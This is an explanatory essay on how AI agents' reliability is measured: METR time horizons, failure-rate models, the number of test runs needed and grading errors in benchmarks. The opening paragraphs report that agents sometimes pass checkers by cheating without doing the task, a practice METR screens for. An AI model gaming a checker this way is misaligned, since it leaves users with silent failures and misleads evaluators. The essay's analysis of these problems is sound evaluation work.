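Cheating can affect the estimated horizon even more than the choice of tasks. Agents sometimes satisfy the checker without doing the task. METR uses language models and keywords to search its records for such runs, and people review the suspicious ones before the results go into the curve. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Counting cheating runs as successes gives higher estimates. The longest task in the January 2026 set is only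 about one-ninth as long as 270 hours.

For a user, a run that passes the checker by cheating is a silent failure, so the lower figure is more useful. It may still be too high if reviewers missed some cheating, or too low if the agent could have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on.

### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

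Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes both figures from a report by The Information.

The original paper found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. The January 2026 tasks gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November figure of roughly 110 days is much shorter than the original seven months, but it doesn't show further acceleration over the January estimate for models since 2024. Changing the tasks can also shift these numbers. In January, the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which by itself made progress look faster.

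If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be a little under 8 hours with the shared slope of about 0.84, and under 4 hours with Opus 4.5's slope of 0.58. The 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes with the first slope and about 1 minute with the second. These are calculations from a rounded figure, and METR's 4-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview remains a firmer guide to 80% performance, though for an older model. Naam also mentions a rule of thumb for models METR hasn't tested, which is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks. The rule describes the models METR tested earlier and may not hold for later ones.

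The November results were weaker on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent with a working-week horizon on tasks with a clear right answer may therefore not have the same horizon when it has to decide which problem is worth working on.

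### What a 50% horizon says about reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, objects that a 50% success rate does not show whether a system can do a job reliably. Two agents that fail half the time on four-hour tasks have the same 50% horizon, even if one succeeds on nearly all ten-minute tasks and the other fails a fifth of them.

One of METR's two reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon is practical. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Broken tasks would also distort the result far more. If errors make 1% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent scores 99%, and an agent with a true failure rate of 1% appears to fail about twice as often as it does.

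Errors of this kind are common even in carefully made benchmarks. In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed the definition of 40 others, almost a third of the set in total. It generally did so because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. Such errors have a limited effect on a 50% horizon but could determine a 99% horizon.

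METR's other reason is that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the true horizons at higher levels to follow a similar trend. If the slope stays the same, the horizon at every level doubles equally fast, and a high-reliability horizon simply arrives later. The delay is

delay = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon / horizon at level p)

If time horizons double every 3.6 months and the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about eight months after the 50% horizon does. The 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about two years and four months with the shared slope, and by nearly three and a half years with the slope from Opus 4.5.

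The delay at 80% has recently been closer to a year. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, had a 50% horizon of about an hour on the same tasks. The formula also gives about a year with the same doubling time and Opus 4.6's own ratio of about 10.

The delay at 99% has much less support. METR has measured two levels, 50% and 80%, and agents fail often at both, mostly because the tasks are too hard. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time may fail for other reasons, such as a slip on a trivial step, an ambiguous instruction or a lost connection, and better reasoning won't necessarily make those failures rarer at the same rate. Even the 80% trend can differ from the 50% trend for months, as it seemed to between o3 and Opus 4.5.

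Marcus is right that an airline or an accountant can't tell from a 50% horizon of 12 hours whether an agent can handle ten-minute jobs unattended, which is the use that matters most to them. But "nothing" goes too far. Under METR's best-predicting model, which uses the same slope for every agent, the agent with the longer 50% horizon also has the longer horizon at every other success level. The 50% figure can then help users choose between agents, but they still have to test the chosen one on short tasks of the kind it will do. How quickly small failure rates build up on longer jobs depends on whether the chance of failing stays constant or falls as the work goes on.

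### Human success rates as a yardstick

Another proposal is to compare the agent with people instead of using fixed success rates such as 50% and 99%. The horizon would then be the longest task on which the agent succeeds at least as often as a skilled person.

The 50% threshold is attractive because people fail too. In the original METR study, by Kwa and colleagues, 286 of the 558 human attempts used for the longer tasks succeeded, or 51%. An agent that passes half of such tasks may be doing about as well as the people METR hired. METR also mentions research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks, so a person's own 99% horizon could be very short.

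Human failure rates also belong in the decision to hand over work. The earlier comparison between an agent and a person who charges H assumed that the person makes no mistakes. If the person fails with probability f, the agent is the better choice when

agent's failure probability < f + H / (G + L)

where G is the gain from a success and L the loss from an undetected failure. In the earlier example, the agent needed 95% reliability to replace a perfect person. If the person fails 4% of the time, 91% is enough.

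Human success rates have serious weaknesses as a general yardstick, though, partly because they depend on who takes the test. In one of Kwa and colleagues' experiments, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. An agent could beat the contractors and still be worse than the maintainers, whom it would replace. METR's contractors were also working as fast as they could, and someone who takes more care would presumably fail less often.

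The result can be very sensitive to small errors in the human data. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, while people have a 50% horizon of 20 hours and a slope of 0.5. The agent is then at least as reliable as people on tasks of up to about 56 minutes. METR can measure the human horizon only roughly, and if it is 16 hours instead, one fifth lower, the limit about triples to 2 hours and 51 minutes. If both curves had the same slope, they would never cross, and the agent would be better at every length or at none.

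Long tasks make this worse, because few people have attempted them. The original set also included only tasks that at least one person had completed, so a comparison on them leaves out work that an agent might do but the available people could not.

Equal success rates don't mean equal losses, either, if a contractor admits to giving up on a task and the agent fails silently.

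## How small failure rates add up over a long job

A time horizon shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that a long job has more steps, and every step is another chance to fail. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability s, that the steps are independent, and that one failed step ruins the job. Then

success on n steps = s^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 10-step job 90% of the time, but a 100-step job only 37% of the time. For a 100-step job, the formula gives these requirements:

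| Success on the whole job | Success needed per step | Step failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.31% | 1 in 145 |
| 80% | 99.78% | 1 in 449 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 1 in 9,950 |

Going from 50% to 99% on the whole job means cutting step failures about 69-fold.

Small improvements add up in the same way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps an agent can finish at reliability level p:

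steps = ln(p) / ln(s)

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of completing a job of about 693 steps. On a benchmark of one-step questions, that improvement is 0.9 percentage points and looks like almost no progress.

### A constant failure rate

METR measures tasks in human minutes instead of steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant failure rate for each minute a person would need. The failure rate here is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If h is the agent's 50% horizon and t the length of the task, then

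success probability = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. It assumes that an agent is no more likely to fail in the hundredth minute than in the first, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord's reasoning was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, all of which have to succeed. The model then gives the same answer for one 60-minute task as for six 10-minute tasks in a row. It also fixes the horizon at every other reliability level:

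horizon at level p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about 1/69. When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Its 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon instead of a third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

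### A failure rate that falls

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, k:

success probability = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the job goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. The estimate for people was 0.37. People would therefore do better than agents with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

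The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Take an agent with horizons of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5. A constant rate can match only one of these figures, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.48 matches both:

| Reliability level | Constant rate, from the 50% figure | Constant rate, from the 80% figure | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
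| 50% | 289 min | 84 min | 289 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 13 min | 6 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 73 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

On the Weibull curve, the failure rate is about 2.2% per minute after one minute and 0.26% after an hour. The constant rate that matches the 50% figure is 0.24% per minute throughout. The Weibull curve therefore gives a lower success rate than the constant rate on one-minute tasks (95.5% versus 99.8%) and a higher one on 24-hour tasks (22% versus 3%).

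The constant failure rate looks like a worse fit here because it gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes instead of 27. Some of that gap could be noise, since the low end of METR's interval for the 50% horizon was 110 minutes, and a constant rate would then give an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

The two curves start from the same 50% figure but differ by a factor of about 100 at 99%. Four minutes is enough for a small office task, such as answering a routine email, but 2.5 seconds is too short for almost anything. Someone who needs 99% reliability therefore can't tell from the two published horizons whether the agent can do any useful work at that level.

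More data of the same kind hasn't settled which curve is right, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". He reports that when Hamilton fitted both curves to METR's results, the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve was one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's usual logistic curve, though the logistic curve fitted slightly better. In METR's own comparison, the two curves predicted results about equally well on tasks left out of the fit.

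### Easy and hard tasks in one average

An agent's average failure rate can fall over time even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose that half of its tasks have a constant failure rate of 1% per minute and the other half 0.1%. The average rate starts at 0.55% per minute. After five hours it is only 0.16%, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks and the tasks still running are mostly easy. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

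Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever METR's logistic curve has a slope below 1, as it does for most recent agents, the failure rate during each task could be falling, constant or rising. No amount of data on single runs would show which.

Repeated runs can help test whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. If the rate is constant and the same for both tasks, the agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a two-hour task once, because either way it has to work for 120 minutes without failing. If the rate fell during a task, the agent would be more likely to pass the single two-hour run, because the second hour would be less risky than the first.

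Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which estimated the task length at which an agent has even odds of passing four runs out of four. On average, it was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant failure rate during a task would make it 4 times shorter, and a falling rate would make it shorter still, so the evidence suggests that the rate, if anything, rises. At the measured ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have even odds of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of about two hours.

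Zhao analyzed METR's run records for both its original tasks and the January 2026 set. No model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate in either set. In the older set, the five strongest models all showed evidence of a rising rate. This held when Zhao compared only runs started at different times, which makes it less likely that a shared fault caused the runs to agree. In the newer set, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising rate when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when he used only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

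These results depend on the assumptions that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder from the start, Zhao's method would show a rising failure rate even if the agent never became more likely to fail as it worked. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

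Longer tasks probably differ in kind from shorter ones. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a forum post based on experience at METR, suggests that they tend to need more judgment, specialist knowledge and time management. A one-minute programming task might be writing a ten-line function, while an eight-hour one involves design decisions. The post also warns against treating the minutes a task takes a human as the number of steps it takes an agent.

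### Repairing errors and spreading them

The formula s^n assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. If it notices and repairs a share r of its failed steps in time, the formula becomes

success on n steps = (1 − (1 − s)(1 − r))^n

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right finishes a 100-step job 13% of the time if it repairs no mistakes, and 82% of the time if it repairs nine in ten. With those repairs, it finishes much more often than an agent that gets 99% of its steps right but repairs no mistakes, which finishes 37% of the time.

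Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because they stay in the agent's input. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake.

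Sinha and colleagues then changed the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Models were less accurate when the record contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect on turn 100 with an error-free record, but errors in the record made them less accurate too.

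Self-conditioning begins only after a model's first mistake, so it doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B's error-free runs ended so soon. It matters in jobs where the agent could still recover, because it makes recovery less likely, but not in jobs that a single mistake ruins.

Models that reason before answering did much better. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test with all the words in one message, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 numbers for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 9,750 additions. That is almost the rate needed for 99% success on 100 steps, but most of an agent's steps are harder than adding a number.

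Telling models to check their own work was less effective. Some Gemma models became more accurate at first, then ran out of room in their context windows because the checks were so long. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting old turns from the record helped, but this works only when the agent no longer needs them.

A later experiment shows that an error can persist when nothing outside the model corrects it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model with reasoning switched off, process a ledger one record at a time. The model had to number each record, add two figures and report any record it had seen before. When Serval raised one of the record numbers by 10, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each new message began with the correct number,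 the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Serval also found that different parts of a job can have different failure rates. Over 400 steps without interference, the model never lost count. But its failure rate for recognizing repeated records rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The second half was harder because some repeats referred to records from 150 or 300 steps earlier. The model also began to report new records as repeats.

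Agents on realistic tasks often ignore evidence of their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues had the AI model Claude read the records of 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. This doesn't show that early steps were the riskiest, because a run can drag on after an error, as it did for the agent waiting for Alex Turner. The researchers also looked only at failures,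 so their figures leave out every run in which an agent made a mistake and repaired it.

### Success by task duration in *Beyond pass@1*

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested how success changes with task length on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They divided the tasks equally into four groups by the time a person would need. Ten open models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, attempted each task three times with each of two set-ups, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. These are some of the pass rates with the simpler set-up:

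| Model | Up to 5 min | 5 to 30 min | 30 to 120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

GLM-4.5 Air had the highest pass rate of the ten models on the shortest tasks but came fourth on the longest. A buyer who used the short-task results to choose a model for long jobs would have picked the wrong one.

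The paper defines a curve of pass^k against task length, but its tables give only pass rates and partial credit. Pass^3 must lie between the cube of the pass rate and the pass rate itself. For DeepSeek V3, that range is 80% to 93% on the shortest tasks and 51% to 80% on the longest. Another table in the paper puts the pass rate on the longest tasks at 82%, so the two ranges could overlap a little. Repeated success almost certainly became less likely as tasks got longer, but the size of the drop is unknown.

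Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than a constant failure rate per step would predict. They count a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as one of up to 5 minutes. This roughly fits their software examples, where a short task takes 4 to 6 tool calls and a long one takes 15 to 25. At a constant failure rate, Qwen3 30B should have passed 33% of the long tasks, and it passed 22%. But DeepSeek V3 did better than predicted, passing 85% instead of 74%.

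As tasks got longer in human minutes, success fell much more slowly than Ord's constant failure rate predicts. If a typical short task takes 3 minutes and a typical long one takes an hour, DeepSeek V3 should have passed only 23% of the long tasks. The average pass rate didn't fall between the two groups with the longest tasks.

The paper attributes the faster declines to clustered errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if the failure rate per step is fixed, clustering slows the decline. An agent with a 5% failure rate on each of ten steps finishes 60% of its jobs if the failures are independent. If all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, it finishes 95%. The decline can be faster only if the failure rate per step is higher on long tasks, either because the steps are harder or because the agent repairs fewer of its mistakes.

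The early failures suggest that the steps in longer tasks are harder. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of a task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Long tasks may have longer first parts, but these agents were failing well before the full length of the job could affect them.

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average share of the work completed fell from 90% to 44% in software but only from 74% to 71% in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. If each call had a 98% chance of success, all the calls would succeed 89% of the time in a 6-call task and 67% of the time in a 20-call task. A company can therefore learn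 more from counting the calls an agent makes on the company's own tasks than from measuring how long its staff take to do them.

In the second set-up, agents could write notes to themselves, which they saw at every step. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, the notes helped none of the ten models and made six worse. Kimi K2.5 completed 71% of the work with notes and 85% without. In Serval's experiment a reminder did help, but it came from outside the model and was always correct. Writing notes also used some of the agents' limited steps and text. Those limits may have lowered the results on long tasks in both set-ups.

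### Splitting a long job

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 79.8% to its short-task rate of 92.9%. But the whole job succeeds only if every piece does. Without checks, four pieces that each have a 92.9% chance of success would all succeed only 74% of the time.

Splitting a long job into pieces helps when something checks each piece before the next one begins. If an agent finishes a 100-step job half the time, and the job is split into ten equal pieces, each piece succeeds 93.3% of the time. If a perfect checker rejects failed pieces and the agent gets one retry at each, the whole job succeeds about 96% of the time and takes about 7% more work. With a single check at the end and one retry of the whole job, it would succeed 75% of the time and take 50% more work on average.

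This calculation assumes that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. That may be too optimistic when the agent starts again with the same bad plan. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after going back to an earlier point. Going back would have been enough in only 35 of the runs.

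## How many tests it takes to show high reliability

Long jobs can require steps that succeed more than 99.9% of the time, and a short test can't show whether an agent is that reliable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes 20 runs in a row about 12% of the time, so a perfect score on 20 runs is weak evidence of 99% reliability.

To find out how many runs are enough, take a borderline agent, one whose success probability R only just meets the requirement. Its chance of passing n independent runs without a failure is R^n. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%. In general, for a confidence level C,

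n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, use this formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. For AI agents, it gives 299 passes for 99% reliability and 2,995 for 99.9%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the failure rate that the job allows.

A test that allows one failure needs more runs. The chance that the borderline agent fails at most once is R^n + n(1 − R)R^(n−1), and n has to bring this down to 5%. For 99% reliability, that takes 473 runs:

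| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Runs with no failure | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The tester has to decide before starting how many failures to allow. Someone who plans 299 runs but extends the test to 473 after a single failure gives a borderline agent a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Testing many agents also makes a false pass more likely. If a buyer gives the 299-run test to 20 agents that all fall just short of 99% reliability, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes.

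Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that is 99.5% reliable completes 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable does so 74% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 runs raises these chances to 32% and 92%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing a test for 99% reliability therefore needs an agent that fails much less than 1% of the time.

An agent that passes at 95% confidence doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being at least 99% reliable, because that chance also depends on how reliable the agent was likely to be before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that when a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it only a one-half chance of running for the same time again without failing. By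 the same reasoning, an agent that has just passed 299 runs in a row has about even odds of passing the next 299.

### Why repeated runs count for less

The formula works only if each test is a new random draw from the work the agent will do. The results also have to be unconnected, apart from coming from the same agent. For example, a server outage during testing, leftover files, or near-identical tasks would connect them.

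Suppose an agent always mishandles one kind of ticket, which makes up 2% of an airline's requests. A random sample of 299 requests would almost certainly include some of these tickets. But if the tester took 299 examples from a training manual that doesn't mention this kind of ticket, the agent could pass every test. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the reliability of ordinary software also depends on where people use it, so test cases have to be statistically representative of that use.

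Repeated runs of one task are not new draws. How much they count depends on the correlation between them, which follows from Milletarì and Kundu's two variances, one across tasks and one for a single run:

correlation = V_tasks / (V_tasks + V_runs)

With N tasks and n runs of each, the pass rate is as precise as if the agent had run once on each of

N × n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

different tasks. With 30 tasks, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.6, 300 runs are worth 300 / 6.4, or about 47. Even unlimited runs of the same 30 tasks would never be worth more than 50.

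A correlation of 0.6 is not unusually high. The mixed agent described earlier has a correlation of 0.67. For GPT-6 Astra on Thinkingbox, the error bars imply a correlation of about 0.85, so its 10,140 runs gave only about as much information as 590 runs that were each on a different task.

If an agent passes all 300 runs on 30 tasks, the reliability they demonstrate is roughly as follows:

| Correlation between runs of one task | What 300 runs are worth | Reliability shown with 95% confidence |
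|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 99.0% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 96.4% |
| 0.6 | 47 | 93.8% |
| 1 | 30 | 90.5% |

A tester who sees only passes can't estimate the correlation between runs of the same task. If the agent's rare failures are equally likely on every task, all 300 runs count, but if it always fails certain kinds of task and never fails the rest, only the 30 tasks count. It is therefore safer to use 299 different tasks. Repeated runs are enough only when the user needs the agent for one fixed job, and even then the data in the job should vary as much as they will in real use.

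### What a 99% time horizon would need

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original time-horizon paper, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, nearly the same number as in the zero-failure rule. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks across all lengths. If each range covered one doubling of task length, going from one minute to about eight and a half hours would take nine ranges, or about 2,700 tasks.

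The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind of task that an agent gets wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found one such kind for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 students, the model correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then rounded this whole number up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar questions whose answer was a prime number.

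Kwa's other condition is that far less than 1% of the tasks have grading errors. If 2% of the tasks at every length are broken, even a perfect agent scores only 98%, so every agent's 99% horizon is zero. METR's usual curve would hide this by giving a tiny horizon instead of zero, because it always rises above 99% for short enough tasks.

Broken tasks can also make a perfect agent fail a zero-failure test. If 2% of tasks are broken, the agent has about a 1 in 400 chance of passing 299 tasks in a row. For it to have a 90% chance, at most about 1 task in 2,800 could be broken.

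### How common grading errors are

Published benchmarks have far more errors than that. Princeton left 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks out of its study. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, those tasks had problems such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Agents can still pass some of them. Four of the agents listed score above 52%, which would be the maximum if all 24 were impossible, and the best of them scores 58.8%. But where the answer key is wrong, an agent may have to do the wrong thing to pass.

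Even careful checking can leave many errors in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified was meant to be the corrected version of an older benchmark. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those problems, which the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit didn't cover the other 362 problems.

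In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.

Some models passed faulty tasks, probably because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. Passing a task this way is poor evidence of how well a model would do on new work. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI marks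 it as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems.

Some of the remaining failures are model errors rather than benchmark errors. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks to make what they call platinum versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, then corrected wrong answers and removed badly written questions. One arithmetic problem began "You had 14 bags" and asked how many bags there were, but the answer key said 2.

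The effect varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Most of the apparent failures on SVAMP came from bad questions, but nearly all of those on Winograd were real model errors. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

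Even these cleaned sets are too small to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence. The largest has 274 questions. OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, made no mistakes on the 273 cleaned SVAMP questions, which shows a reliability of at least 98.9%. A perfect score on the smallest set, which has 100 questions, shows a reliability of at least 97%.

The cleaning also misses some errors because nobody inspected the questions on which every model agreed with the answer key. Human reviewers make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their work with another team's corrections to 100 of the same questions and found one disagreement, where an expert on the other team had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even one mistake in 100 questions is too many when testing for 99% reliability.

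A company that writes its own test can have someone examine every failure and discard broken tasks. The reviewer should judge each task by its instructions, because reviewers may be tempted to blame the task when an agent they favor fails. Someone also has to inspect a sample of the passes. If the checker misses half of all failures, an agent needs 598 passes instead of 299 to show 99% reliability.

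### The limits that safety engineers found

Aircraft engineers faced a much harder version of this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

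Engineers had hoped to save time by measuring how fast a program improved as they fixed its bugs, then projecting the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. For one program, the trend would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Testing reveals the most frequent faults first, so each remaining one takes longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, testers needed to run the system for about 22 × 289 units of time to raise the average interval between failures to 289 units. To raise it to 1,054 units, they needed about 70 × 1,054.

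Few office jobs need a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion, and most agents are much easier to test than a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second. The length of a test depends on the number of inputs it must cover. Butler and Finelli calculate that the million-year test would take 1.3 years for a system that received one input a day, if testers could try each input in a tenth of a second. They add that someone must also check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

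For agents, this checking may be the largest part of the work. If each result took 109 minutes to review, as in GDPval, 299 results would take 543 hours. The 2,995 results needed for 99.9% would take about 5,400 hours, more than two and a half years of full-time work. A 99.9% claim is therefore realistic mainly for tasks that software can check quickly and accurately.

Another way to seek high reliability is to have two agents do each task and compare their answers, which reveals a failure whenever the answers differ. If each agent is 99% reliable and they fail independently, both fail on only 1 task in 10,000. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. If all of the agents' failures fall on the hardest 2% of tasks, and each agent fails a random half of those, both fail on 1 task in 200, which is 50 times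 as often as if their failures were independent.

Other evidence can help, such as a simple design, a developer's good record or a formal proof. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even a combination of these couldn't establish the extreme reliability that aircraft need. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recognizes that such high reliability is very difficult to show by statistical testing.

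### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems that have had enough real-world use to support claims about uncommon failures. Waymo compared the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026 with human driving in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% less common than with human drivers.

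The 95% figure comes from about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but the upper end of its 95% interval is about nine, which is still roughly 85% below the human figure.

Deaths alone are harder to assess. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than the average American driver. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's total is only now close to 275 million miles. The national average also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

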